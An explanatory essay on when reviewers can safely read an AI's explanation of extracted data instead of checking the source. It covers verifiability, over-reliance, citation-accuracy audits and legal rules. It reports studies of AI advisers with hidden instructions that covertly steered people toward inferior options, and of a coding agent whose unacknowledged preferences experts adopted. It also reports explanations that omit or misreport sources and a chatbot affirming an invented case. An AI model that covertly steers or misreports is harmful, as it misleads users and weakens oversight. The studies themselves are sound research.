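# Reading an AI's explanation instead of checking its sources: when it is safe and how to test it

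## What it means to read an explanation instead of the source

Organisations increasingly use AI systems to extract facts from long documents, and they usually ask a person to approve the result. Medical researchers do this when they combine the findings of many clinical trials in a systematic review. The AI reads, say, forty trial reports and fills in a table with a row for each trial and a column for each fact the researchers want, such as the number of patients, the dose, and how many patients finished the trial. It gives a reason beside each entry. A reviewer then approves or rejects each entry, either by checking the trial report or by reading only the AI's reason, which substitutes the explanation for the source.

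Working tools already follow this pattern. *EviStreams* (2026) describes one that shows every extracted value next to the passage it came from. Two reviewers independently accept or correct each value, and an adjudicator settles their disagreements. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in literature reviews, warns that extraction errors are hard to notice later because one wrong figure can silently corrupt the statistics that researchers build on it.

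### Answer, explanation and source

Suppose the AI enters its answer, 212, in the column for patients who completed a trial. Its explanation is, "The trial enrolled 240 patients and 28 withdrew, which leaves 212." The source is the trial report. A table on its ninth page lists 28 withdrawals before week 12 and another 11 between week 12 and the end of the trial at week 24, so the correct entry is 201.

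The reviewer learns very little from the answer alone. They would notice an odd figure such as 2,120 for a trial of this size, but 212 looks plausible. The explanation shows how the AI arrived at the number, or at least one way of arriving at it, so the reviewer can redo the subtraction and see that "completed" means "did not withdraw". If the explanation had subtracted 28 from 240 and got 222, or had counted patients who never started treatment, a careful reader would notice without opening the report. But the explanation gives no independent evidence for the 28. Both figures come from the report and the arithmetic is right, but the explanation leaves out 11 patients, whom the reviewer can find only by opening the report. Source fidelity is whether an explanation reports its sources accurately and without misleading omissions, and it needs its own test.

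### The kinds of explanation, and what products show

"Explanation" can refer to several kinds of text. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of that trace. An after-the-fact explanation is a justification written once the answer is fixed, such as a chatbot's reply when a reviewer asks why it entered 212. Any of these may also include citations, such as page numbers, links or quoted passages.

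Most reviewers who use the leading commercial models never see a reasoning trace. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning of Claude models. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, and the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return it only if asked. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Gemini models. By contrast, DeepSeek's interface returns the reasoning text alongside the answer, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*.

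A summary therefore puts a second model between the reviewer and the first, and that second model can leave out an important step. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that people often take the trace itself as a record of how the model reached its answer, despite evidence that it need not be one. An explanation can have process faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning shown is what led to the answer, without source fidelity, and vice versa.

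Data extraction tools rely on citations. *Start a systematic review*, a help page for the research assistant Elicit, says that users can click through to supporting quotes and reasoning. Paperguide's *How to use Extract Data* describes a panel that opens when the user clicks a cell. The panel shows the quoted sentence first, highlighted in its surrounding passage where the full text is available, and the AI's reasoning at the bottom. This layout doesn't show whether the model generated the reasoning before or after the extracted value.

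A quotation gives the reviewer text that the AI did not write, but the AI still chose which text to quote. In the example above, it could quote the line about 28 withdrawals word for word, and the entry would still be wrong. *EviSearch* (2026), which presents a system for extracting clinical trial data, gives a sense of the gap between having a quotation and being correct. The system attaches a page number and a supporting quotation to every value it includes in the table, and its overall accuracy is 91.7%.

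### Why people want the substitution

The most obvious reason to read an explanation instead of the source is to save time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how much time AI saves once people have checked its work, assumes that looking up one figure takes three minutes and that a missed error wastes ten hours. Its task is a brief with three financial figures for each of three companies. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, which is worth spending only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27 minutes divided by 600). These times were chosen for an experiment on AI reviewers, not measured in people, but they are reasonable enough to use here. At three minutes per entry, one reviewer would need 50 hours to look up all 1,000 entries in a table of forty trials and twenty-five columns, and two independent reviewers would need 100 hours between them.

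If people still do all of that checking, AI help may save them little time. One randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, measured a mean of 27.5 minutes with AI help and 34.5 minutes by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), however, clinical research coordinators worked substantially faster with AI help and also scored higher. Both studies compare AI help with manual work, so neither isolates the effect of skipping the source. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI tools in regulated firms, argues that the commercially relevant quantity is the share of output that a person must still inspect, not accuracy.

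More output makes the shortage of human checking time worse. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models this as a capacity constraint. A share *m* of the checking can be automated at any volume, and the rest draws on a fixed supply of human time, with each item taking κ. If *m* is 0.2 and the available people can cover half of what remains, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles and staffing stays the same, the share falls to 0.4. Reading explanations instead of sources is attractive because it lowers κ. If it takes half as long, the same staff can cover everything at the original volume. But the model counts only how many items are checked, so it leaves out the risk that reading an explanation may be a worse check than opening the source.

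Firms often cannot drop human review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems and to be able to detect anomalies in them. It also argues that review becomes nominal once there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle. Having reviewers read explanations looks like a compromise between checking everything in full and approving it unchecked.

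An AI may be better at the task than the person reviewing its work, but the reviewer can still be useful on the entries the AI gets wrong, provided that the reviewer's judgement there does not just follow the AI's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an AI fact-checker built at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Paid online raters, who could search the web but had no AI help, averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among several raters reached 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The raters also improved with practice, averaging 82.7% in a later round.

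### Two rates, and why one score will not do

We need two numbers to judge a reviewer. The error-catching rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the reviewer rejects. The correct-acceptance rate is the share of right AI answers that the reviewer accepts. For example, three reviewers might check the same ten entries, of which eight are right and two are wrong.

| Reviewer | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries rejected | Correct judgements |
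|---|---|---|---|
| Ana reads with some care | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 8 of 10 |
| Ben accepts everything | 8 of 8 (100%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 8 of 10 |
| Chloe is suspicious | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 7 of 10 |

Ben ties for the best score without having reviewed anything, while Chloe has the worst score but the only table without an error. When Chloe rejects a correct entry, somebody spends three minutes looking it up, but when Ben accepts a wrong one, a false number goes into the analysis.

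Ben's advantage grows as the AI improves. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, a reviewer's overall score is *a* times the share of right answers they accept, plus (1 − *a*) times the share of errors they catch. Ben accepts everything, so his score is *a*. With an extraction system that is right 91.7% of the time, he scores 91.7%. A reviewer who caught every error but wrongly rejected one right entry in ten would score lower, at 90.8%. An organisation that tracks only how often its reviewers are right cannot tell from that figure whether they catch errors.

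For this reason, Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. They observe that with a nearly perfect AI, people who trust every answer are right most of the time, and every type of explanation appears to work. They also report false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Ana's false trust is 1 in 8, and Ben's is 2 in 10. This figure is useful to whoever receives the finished table, but it depends on how often the AI errs as well as on the reviewer, and a reviewer can lower it by rejecting nearly everything.

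A high average score can also hide poor performance on one type of task. *The Checking Problem* tested four models on several office workflows, and one of them scored 92.7% overall but only 31.9% on reconciling accounts. A reviewer who accepted all of that model's output would usually be right, but would accept wrong answers on more than two-thirds of the reconciliations.

### Over-reliance

Ben's habit resembles what researchers call over-reliance, usually defined as accepting AI output when it is incorrect. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, pairs it with under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance is a behavior rather than an attitude, and *Measuring and mitigating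 overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that it is typically unintentional. Asking reviewers how much they trust the system is therefore a poor way to detect it.

Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting wrong AI answers that the reviewer would have rejected without the AI's help. This is stricter than the usual definition, which also counts mistakes people would have made unaided, and it is the better one for an overseer. On sentences in the low-confidence set that their AI had misjudged, raters working without it were right 61.5% of the time and wrong 38.5%. Only mistakes beyond that 38.5% baseline count as over-reliance.

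### The question to ask

Studies of over-reliance compare a reviewer who has the AI's help with the same reviewer working alone. To decide whether an explanation can replace the source, we need to compare reviewers who have only the explanation with reviewers who have the source, after the AI has filled in the table for both. We should measure how many more errors get past the reviewers with only the explanation, and how much time they save, relative to what reviewers actually do when they have the source.

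Reading an explanation instead of the source should be compared with what reviewers really do, since few of them open every document and miss nothing. People check an answer only when the effort is low enough, as *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes from earlier research. They may not click a link to the source even when it is on the screen. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for literature reviews, observes that developers of systems with a human validation step rarely test whether users trust output that they have not checked.

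Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of the 1,000 entries are wrong. Reviewers catch 90% of wrong entries when they open the source and 60% when they read only the explanation. When the source is one click away, they open it for half the entries, chosen more or less at random, so they catch 75% of the errors and miss 20. Without the source, they miss 32. Substituting the explanation for the source therefore saves 500 lookups, or 25 hours, but lets through 12 more errors, which lose 120 hours at ten hours each. If only 10 entries were wrong, the same reviewers would miss 1.5 more errors on average and lose 15 hours, so substitution would save time overall. The break-even point is an error rate of about 1.7%.

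Substitution would seem to save 50 hours and let through 24 more errors if it were compared with the ideal of opening every source, and both figures would be double the real ones. The two figures may not be overstated equally, however. Reviewers with any experience open the source for entries that look doubtful, and if their doubts are well placed, substitution removes the lookups that were catching errors. The saving is still 25 hours, but the number of extra errors rises above 12. The size of the increase depends on the reviewers and the documents, and an organisation can find it out only by running a trial in which some reviewers have the source and others do not.

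## Deciding whether a claim can be judged from its explanation

An overseer should sort the claims before testing anyone on them, because a trial takes time to set up and the result is predictable for some entries. For example, a reviewer can check a subtraction from the explanation alone, but can't find 11 patients whom the explanation leaves out. Sorting once per column is usually enough, though a single cell can contain several kinds of claim.

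### Four kinds of claim

Some claims come with a proof or calculation that shows every step. Suppose the AI flags a trial report for stating that 37% of the patients in a group of 12 improved. The AI explains that 4 out of 12 is 33% and 5 out of 12 is 42%, so no whole number of patients gives 37%. The reviewer can confirm mentally that the two figures conflict, without opening the report, but can't tell from the explanation whether the report really contains them or which one is wrong.

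A reviewer can check a statement about a named document, such as "the report lists 28 withdrawals before week 12", by reading one passage. The explanation can direct the reviewer to that passage but cannot replace it. Confirming that something is absent is harder. No single passage shows that nobody withdrew after week 12, so the reviewer has to look everywhere a later withdrawal might appear. The entry of 212 completers, which is 240 minus 28, depends on the unstated assumption that nobody else withdrew. Most totals depend on a similar assumption, as do entries such as "no serious side effects" and "funding not reported".

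A statement about the world usually rests on many sources. An AI's literature review might conclude that a drug reduces hospital admissions, and its explanation might list eight trials and how the AI weighed them. From this, the reader can judge whether the conclusion follows from the eight results as described, but not whether the trials were well run or whether the AI missed a ninth that found no benefit. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports interviews with 17 scientists in November 2026, says a researcher must check whether an AI's literature review overlooks conflicting evidence and whether the cited papers support its claims. The reader can find unsupported claims by opening the eight reports, but would need to do a new search to find the ninth trial.

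Finally, some entries are judgement calls with several defensible answers. Suppose nine patients stopped taking the drug but still came to the final visit. One researcher would count them as having completed the trial and another would not. An explanation can show that the AI's choice is reasonable, but not that the alternative is worse, particularly if the AI never mentions the alternative. Checking the trial report doesn't settle the matter either, because both researchers agree about what happened to the nine patients.

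The entry 212 therefore depends on a subtraction, two figures from a document, an unstated claim that there were no other withdrawals, and a definition of "completed". A reader can check only the subtraction from the explanation, and an error in any of the other parts makes the entry wrong.

### Arguments and testimony

Readers can evaluate the reasons in an argument for themselves, so it doesn't matter who wrote it, but when they accept testimony they are taking somebody's word, so it matters how reliable that source is. The subtraction in the example would be just as good if a much weaker model had produced it, whereas the figure of 28 is only as reliable as the AI's reading of withdrawal tables.

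A statement in an explanation is testimony if a reviewer couldn't tell from the explanation alone that it was false. Explanations mix testimony with statements that can be checked on the page, often in the same sentence and in the same confident tone. A reviewer can separate the two by applying this test to each statement.

It can be reasonable to accept testimony. We accept a laboratory's blood test results without repeating the test because the laboratory has a good record. The record is the evidence, so an organisation that wants to accept the AI's figures on this basis needs to know how often the AI gets figures of that kind right, and a well-written explanation can't replace that number.

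People are also poor at noticing bad testimony. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral. Others had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and some of these also used established influence tactics. The advisers with hidden instructions raised the odds that people preferred the inferior option by roughly five to eight times. Yet most participants still called them helpful. In the financial decisions, 97.5% said this of the neutral adviser, 86.8% of the one with only hidden instructions, and 78.9% of the one that also used influence tactics. An extraction tool normally has no such hidden aim, so we can learn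 little about extraction from the size of the shift. The helpfulness ratings are more relevant, because organisations often collect similar feedback from reviewers and treat it as a sign that the explanations work.

### The verifiability argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) turns the distinction into a general theory of when explanations help. It considers a person who receives an AI's recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and makes the final decision. The goal is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. It argues that an explanation helps achieve this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

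Their main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", the person must trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems like this, where finding a solution takes very long but checking one is quick. For instance, it may be hard to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring one connection at a time.

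Most explanations that researchers had tested by 2023 showed which features of a case had most influenced the AI, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of reoffending. Such an explanation describes how the AI reached its prediction but doesn't give the reader a way to check it. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. A person and an AI working together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone in all five tasks where the explanation enabled verification, but in only three of the 24 where it did not. In those three, the team also succeeded when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

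The studies fit the theory closely, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification when they could already see the studies' published results. In two of the listed tasks, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of an AI's written rationale. Fok and Weld classify one as unverifiable and the other, where people could interact with the AI, as verifiable. Someone who had only the task descriptions might have sorted them differently. The theory is plausible, but the list supports it less strongly than predictions made in advance would.

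Two examples show how the theory applies to documents. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, an AI can highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm, and the reader needs nothing else. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI can highlight genuine praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The line about 28 withdrawals misleads in the same way.

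Fok and Weld also point out that verification is often partial or one-sided. A drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would still save most of the work. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution. Similarly, in extraction, a reviewer who finds a mistake in the AI's reasoning has not shown that the entry is wrong. The reviewer must open the report to find the right value, so the explanation has saved no time on that entry.

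In their harder maze problem, there are three exits and the question is which one has the shortest route. They conjecture that showing a path to the AI's chosen exit would help little, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would produce complementary performance. The reader could compare the three lengths, but would still have to trust the AI that no shorter path to any exit exists. That is a claim of absence, like "nobody else withdrew", so an explanation that looks complete can still rest on the AI's testimony.

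The theory implies that an explanation need not be an honest record of how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, a rationalisation made up afterwards is good enough if the reader can use it to verify the answer. This is right for the subtraction, where only the arithmetic matters. It is less reassuring for testimony, because a reader who relies on the AI's word has a reason to care how the AI reached its answer.

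### The cost argument

Even when an explanation makes checking possible, reviewers may not bother to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in earlier studies, the paper suggests, because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Explanations should help when the task is hard and checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task.

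To test this, researchers paid online workers to solve mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved in pilot tests. The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written as directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The five studies had 731 participants, some of whom appear in more than one comparison.

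| Study | Participants compared | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and highlighted path or no explanation | Highlighting reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, with no clear effect on easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340 | Highlighted path or written directions | Over-reliance was higher with written directions on medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286 | How obvious the explanation made the AI's error | Over-reliance fell to 0% with the most obvious version |
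| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 on medium mazes than on easy ones, and 19 more for highlighting than for directions |

These results mostly fit the argument, although the researchers had predicted that highlighting would also help on medium mazes. The estimated effect there was 0.92, with a 95% credible interval from −0.31 to 2.08, compared with 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) on hard mazes. These are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, so we can't use them directly to calculate missed errors.

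The 0% result needs some caution too. In that version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, so the interface in effect marked the AI's mistake. Only 15 people saw that version, and each faced three wrong answers. Zero misses in 45 attempts is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%, even if we treat the attempts as independent.

For document review, the written directions may be the most important condition. Participants who had them over-relied as much as those with no explanation. Written directions contain the same information as a highlighted path, but the reader has to trace them onto the maze one step at a time. Similarly, someone reading a paragraph of reasoning about a trial report has to work out which table or sentence each statement refers to. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos observes that developers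 have few techniques that make checking substantially less work than doing the task, and suggests building more.

In the bonus experiment, with a 50-cent bonus and an AI that is right 80% of the time, somebody who checks perfectly earns an average of 10 cents more per maze than somebody who accepts everything. If the AI were right 98% of the time, checking would earn only 1 cent more. If reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, they will check less as the AI improves, unless checking becomes easier or the organisation gives them another reason to do it.

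### Where both arguments break down

The maze is an easy test because participants could see the whole maze, like document reviewers who always have the source in front of them. The highlighted path showed them which part to look at. The experiments are therefore good evidence for explanations that point to part of a source, but they provide little evidence about explanations that readers use instead of the source. Studies that compare explanations with quoted evidence are a more direct test.

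Missing evidence is a particular problem for the argument for making checks easier. More people will do an easier check, but it still can't catch an error that isn't on the page. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately made every AI error visible, so that faulty explanations would not confuse their results. The maze equivalent of the 11 missing patients would be a picture with a wall erased. The AI's path would look legal, and readers would willingly do the quick check and approve the wrong exit.

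The verifiability argument accounts for this better, since a claim cannot be verified from an explanation that omits the decisive evidence. But a reviewer cannot tell that the evidence is missing without knowing what a complete explanation contains, for example that a 24-week trial should have withdrawal figures up to week 24. A reviewer halfway through 1,000 entries can't be expected to work this out, but an overseer who knows the field can do it beforehand for each column and write it into the reviewers' instructions.

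Both arguments also assume a reader with the necessary skill. Fok and Weld cite older research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos on groups, in which a member who could not have solved a problem must still know enough to recognise the correct answer when somebody presents it. Nearly everyone knows enough to do this with mazes, which is partly why Vasconcelos and colleagues chose them. Extraction often requires more specialised knowledge. Suppose a report gives a standard error of 1.5 for 100 patients, and the AI enters a standard deviation of 15, explaining that the standard deviation is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of patients. Somebody with statistical training can check this in seconds. Somebody who doesn't know the formula has to take the AI's word for it, even though every step is on the page. A column that one team can safely judge from the explanations may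 therefore be unsafe for a team with different skills.

Some evidence of this comes from people who use AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying experience of data science completed the same hiring assessment with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of it. The sample is small, and participants chose how much to delegate, so the study doesn't show that delegation caused the invalid work. It does suggest that expertise affects both whether people can check an agent's work and how they check it.

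### Judgement calls: the trial of fifty analysts

Judgement calls may contain no error to find. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a randomised trial published by Anthropic in October 2026, tested how far experts make such calls themselves when they work with an AI. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, spent about an hour working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme for its members.

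*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four decisions the analysts had to make. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, compare farms' changes over time or their adjusted levels, assess only the enrolled farms or the full membership, and weight farms equally or by production. All of these options were defensible. The choices mattered because the cooperative's board wanted an improvement of about 3% to 4%, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese report on the trial.

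For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

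Many of the analysts may have had no preference. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst took a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. If two options are equally good and you have no view, accepting a sensible suggestion is not a failure of reasoning. Indifference is a less convincing explanation when analysts had already taken a side. When the agent then disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

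The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. An agent that favoured expanding or ending the programme shifted that recommendation by an estimated 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If that result holds up, someone who reviews only the final recommendation will miss the earlier decisions that influenced it.

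The organisation loses an independent opinion in these cases, even though they don't meet the definition of over-reliance, which requires a wrong answer. It may believe that an expert weighed the options when the expert only passed on the AI's choice. The agent's preferences were random in the trial, so they would cancel out over many analyses, but this would not happen in normal use. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned preference. Ten organisations that used the same agent could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

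The agent was probably useful in other ways. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. However, the 11 people in the comparison group had chosen to work without AI, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. Still, an AI can improve the parts of an analysis that people can check while deciding the parts that nobody can.

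The trial has limits. It used a single task with synthetic data, and the researchers told the agent to take sides. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

These analysts had the data in front of them and followed the agent anyway, so requiring reviewers to open the source would not fix the problem. It makes more sense to have reviewers write down their own preference before they see the AI's, as KIberblick recommends. In data extraction, an even simpler remedy is to make the decision before the AI starts. If the review's protocol states that patients who stop the drug but attend the final visit count as having completed the trial, the reviewer can check whether the AI followed that written rule instead of having to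 assess a judgement call.

### Rules that already require the source

In some fields, the law or a professional body has already decided the matter, at least in part. The strictest rules concern legal citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing briefs full of quotations that an AI had invented. The court stated that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". A lawyer under that rule cannot rely on an AI's explanation. An earlier New York case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), shows why. A lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, and it replied that it was.

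The American Bar Association is more flexible about other legal work. Under its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using an AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read every contract if they have compared the tool's summaries with the full documents on a smaller subset and found them accurate. This allows the lawyer to read summaries instead of sources because of the tool's track record, which is the proper basis for accepting testimony.

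In the US, software that supports clinical decisions can fall outside regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets health professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. The software must make the review possible, but doctors do not have to open the underlying study each time. A plain-language account of the software's logic and data can help to satisfy the condition, but a product that offers only fluent reasons, with no way to examine what they rest on, has a weak claim to the exemption.

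Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can interpret the output correctly and override it, and that they remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It doesn't generally require them to open the source. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations planning around these dates can confirm them in the current consolidated text.

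These rules usually don't cover a tool that extracts figures for a systematic review, so whether to check the sources depends on the research team, its protocol and the journal. If a rule requires a person to read the source, as with citations in a California court, reviewers must still read it even if a trial shows that the explanations are perfectly reliable.

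## Checking that the explanation reports its sources correctly

If no rule requires reviewers to open the source, an organisation that wants to rely on the AI's record must first open the sources behind a sample of its explanations and measure how often the explanations misreport them. The sample can't be tiny, because even if a checker finds no faults in 100 explanations, the true fault rate could still be about 3%, or 30 of the 1,000 entries in the table of trials.

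### The procedure

For each explanation in the sample, the checker does four things:

1. Split the explanation into single claims.
2. Check that each cited source exists.
3. Check that the cited passage supports the claim.
4. Search the source independently for anything the explanation leaves out.

Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because one sentence often contains several. The grading instructions in *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains research agents, include the claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. A page that gives only the launch date supports half of that claim. Each claim must also keep its qualifiers. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, requires its judge to preserve all conditions, dates and denominators. In our example, 28 patients withdrew before week 12, and omitting "before week 12" makes the claim false.

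Software can look up whether a cited paper exists, but a person should check any citation the software can't find. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its earlier finding that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced to an existing paper. The software had read the references from PDF files, and identifiers that lost a space in the process looked like invented ones.

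To judge whether a cited passage supports a claim, the checker reads the passage together with its table headings and footnotes. With numbers, the difficulty is often working out which entry the claim refers to, as *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found for papers written by AI agents. For example, a 28 in the withdrawals table could be the figure for one treatment group or for the whole trial. The checker should also judge whether the cited passage supports the claim separately from whether the claim is true given everything in the report. If a claim cites page 9 but only page 12 supports it, the citation is still wrong.

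### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines the two standard scores. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. A system that cited every page of the report after every statement would have high recall and very low precision. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations fully support it together but none does alone.

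Suppose the AI's explanation for the entry 212 contains four statements and five citations.

| Statement | Pages cited | Support from each page | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 240 patients | 2 and 4 | Page 2 none, page 4 full | Yes |
| Patients took the drug twice a day for 24 weeks | 5 and 6 | Page 5 partial (twice a day), page 6 partial (24 weeks) | Yes, by the two together |
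| 28 patients withdrew before week 12 | 9 | Full | Yes |
| No patient switched groups | None | None | No |

Recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%, because only the citation to page 2 fails. The uncited statement may still be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims in chatbots' answers are supported by search results that the chatbot retrieved but did not cite. Low recall therefore means that the reader cannot check many of the statements from the citations, but it does not show that they are false.

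If the AI dropped the fourth statement and the citation to page 2, both scores would rise to 100%. The entry would still be wrong, because neither score accounts for the 11 patients who withdrew later.

### What the audits found

Liu and colleagues measured these scores for four search engines that wrote answers with citations in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They gave each engine 1,450 queries, and 34 trained annotators judged the answers. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. Annotators tended to rate answers as more useful when they came from engines whose citations were less accurate (a correlation of −0.96), though four engines are too few to establish a general rule.

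SourceCheckup, published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, automated the task of checking whether medical answers are supported by their cited sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that SourceCheckup found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. Whole responses fail more often than individual statements partly because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response.

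Newer audits cover research agents, which search the web many times and write a cited report. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. They used another AI model to compare each claim with the page it cited. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which let the models search more, cut the supported share from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

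The method may make the models look worse than they are. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge that assessed relevance received only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the judge of factual support had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down. Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The decline with more searching is more convincing, since the same method produced the figures at every depth.

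The audit closest to our example is *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), which gave agents unsolved medical questions and examined the 4,863 citations in their answers. Only 0.7% pointed to papers that don't exist. Of the rest, 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim according to one AI judge, and 10.6% according to a second. In one case, an agent correctly reported a vaccine's efficacy as about 91% but cited a study of eye disease. No medical experts have confirmed the judges' verdicts, but both figures are far enough above 0.7% to show that a working link is weak evidence that the cited paper supports the claim.

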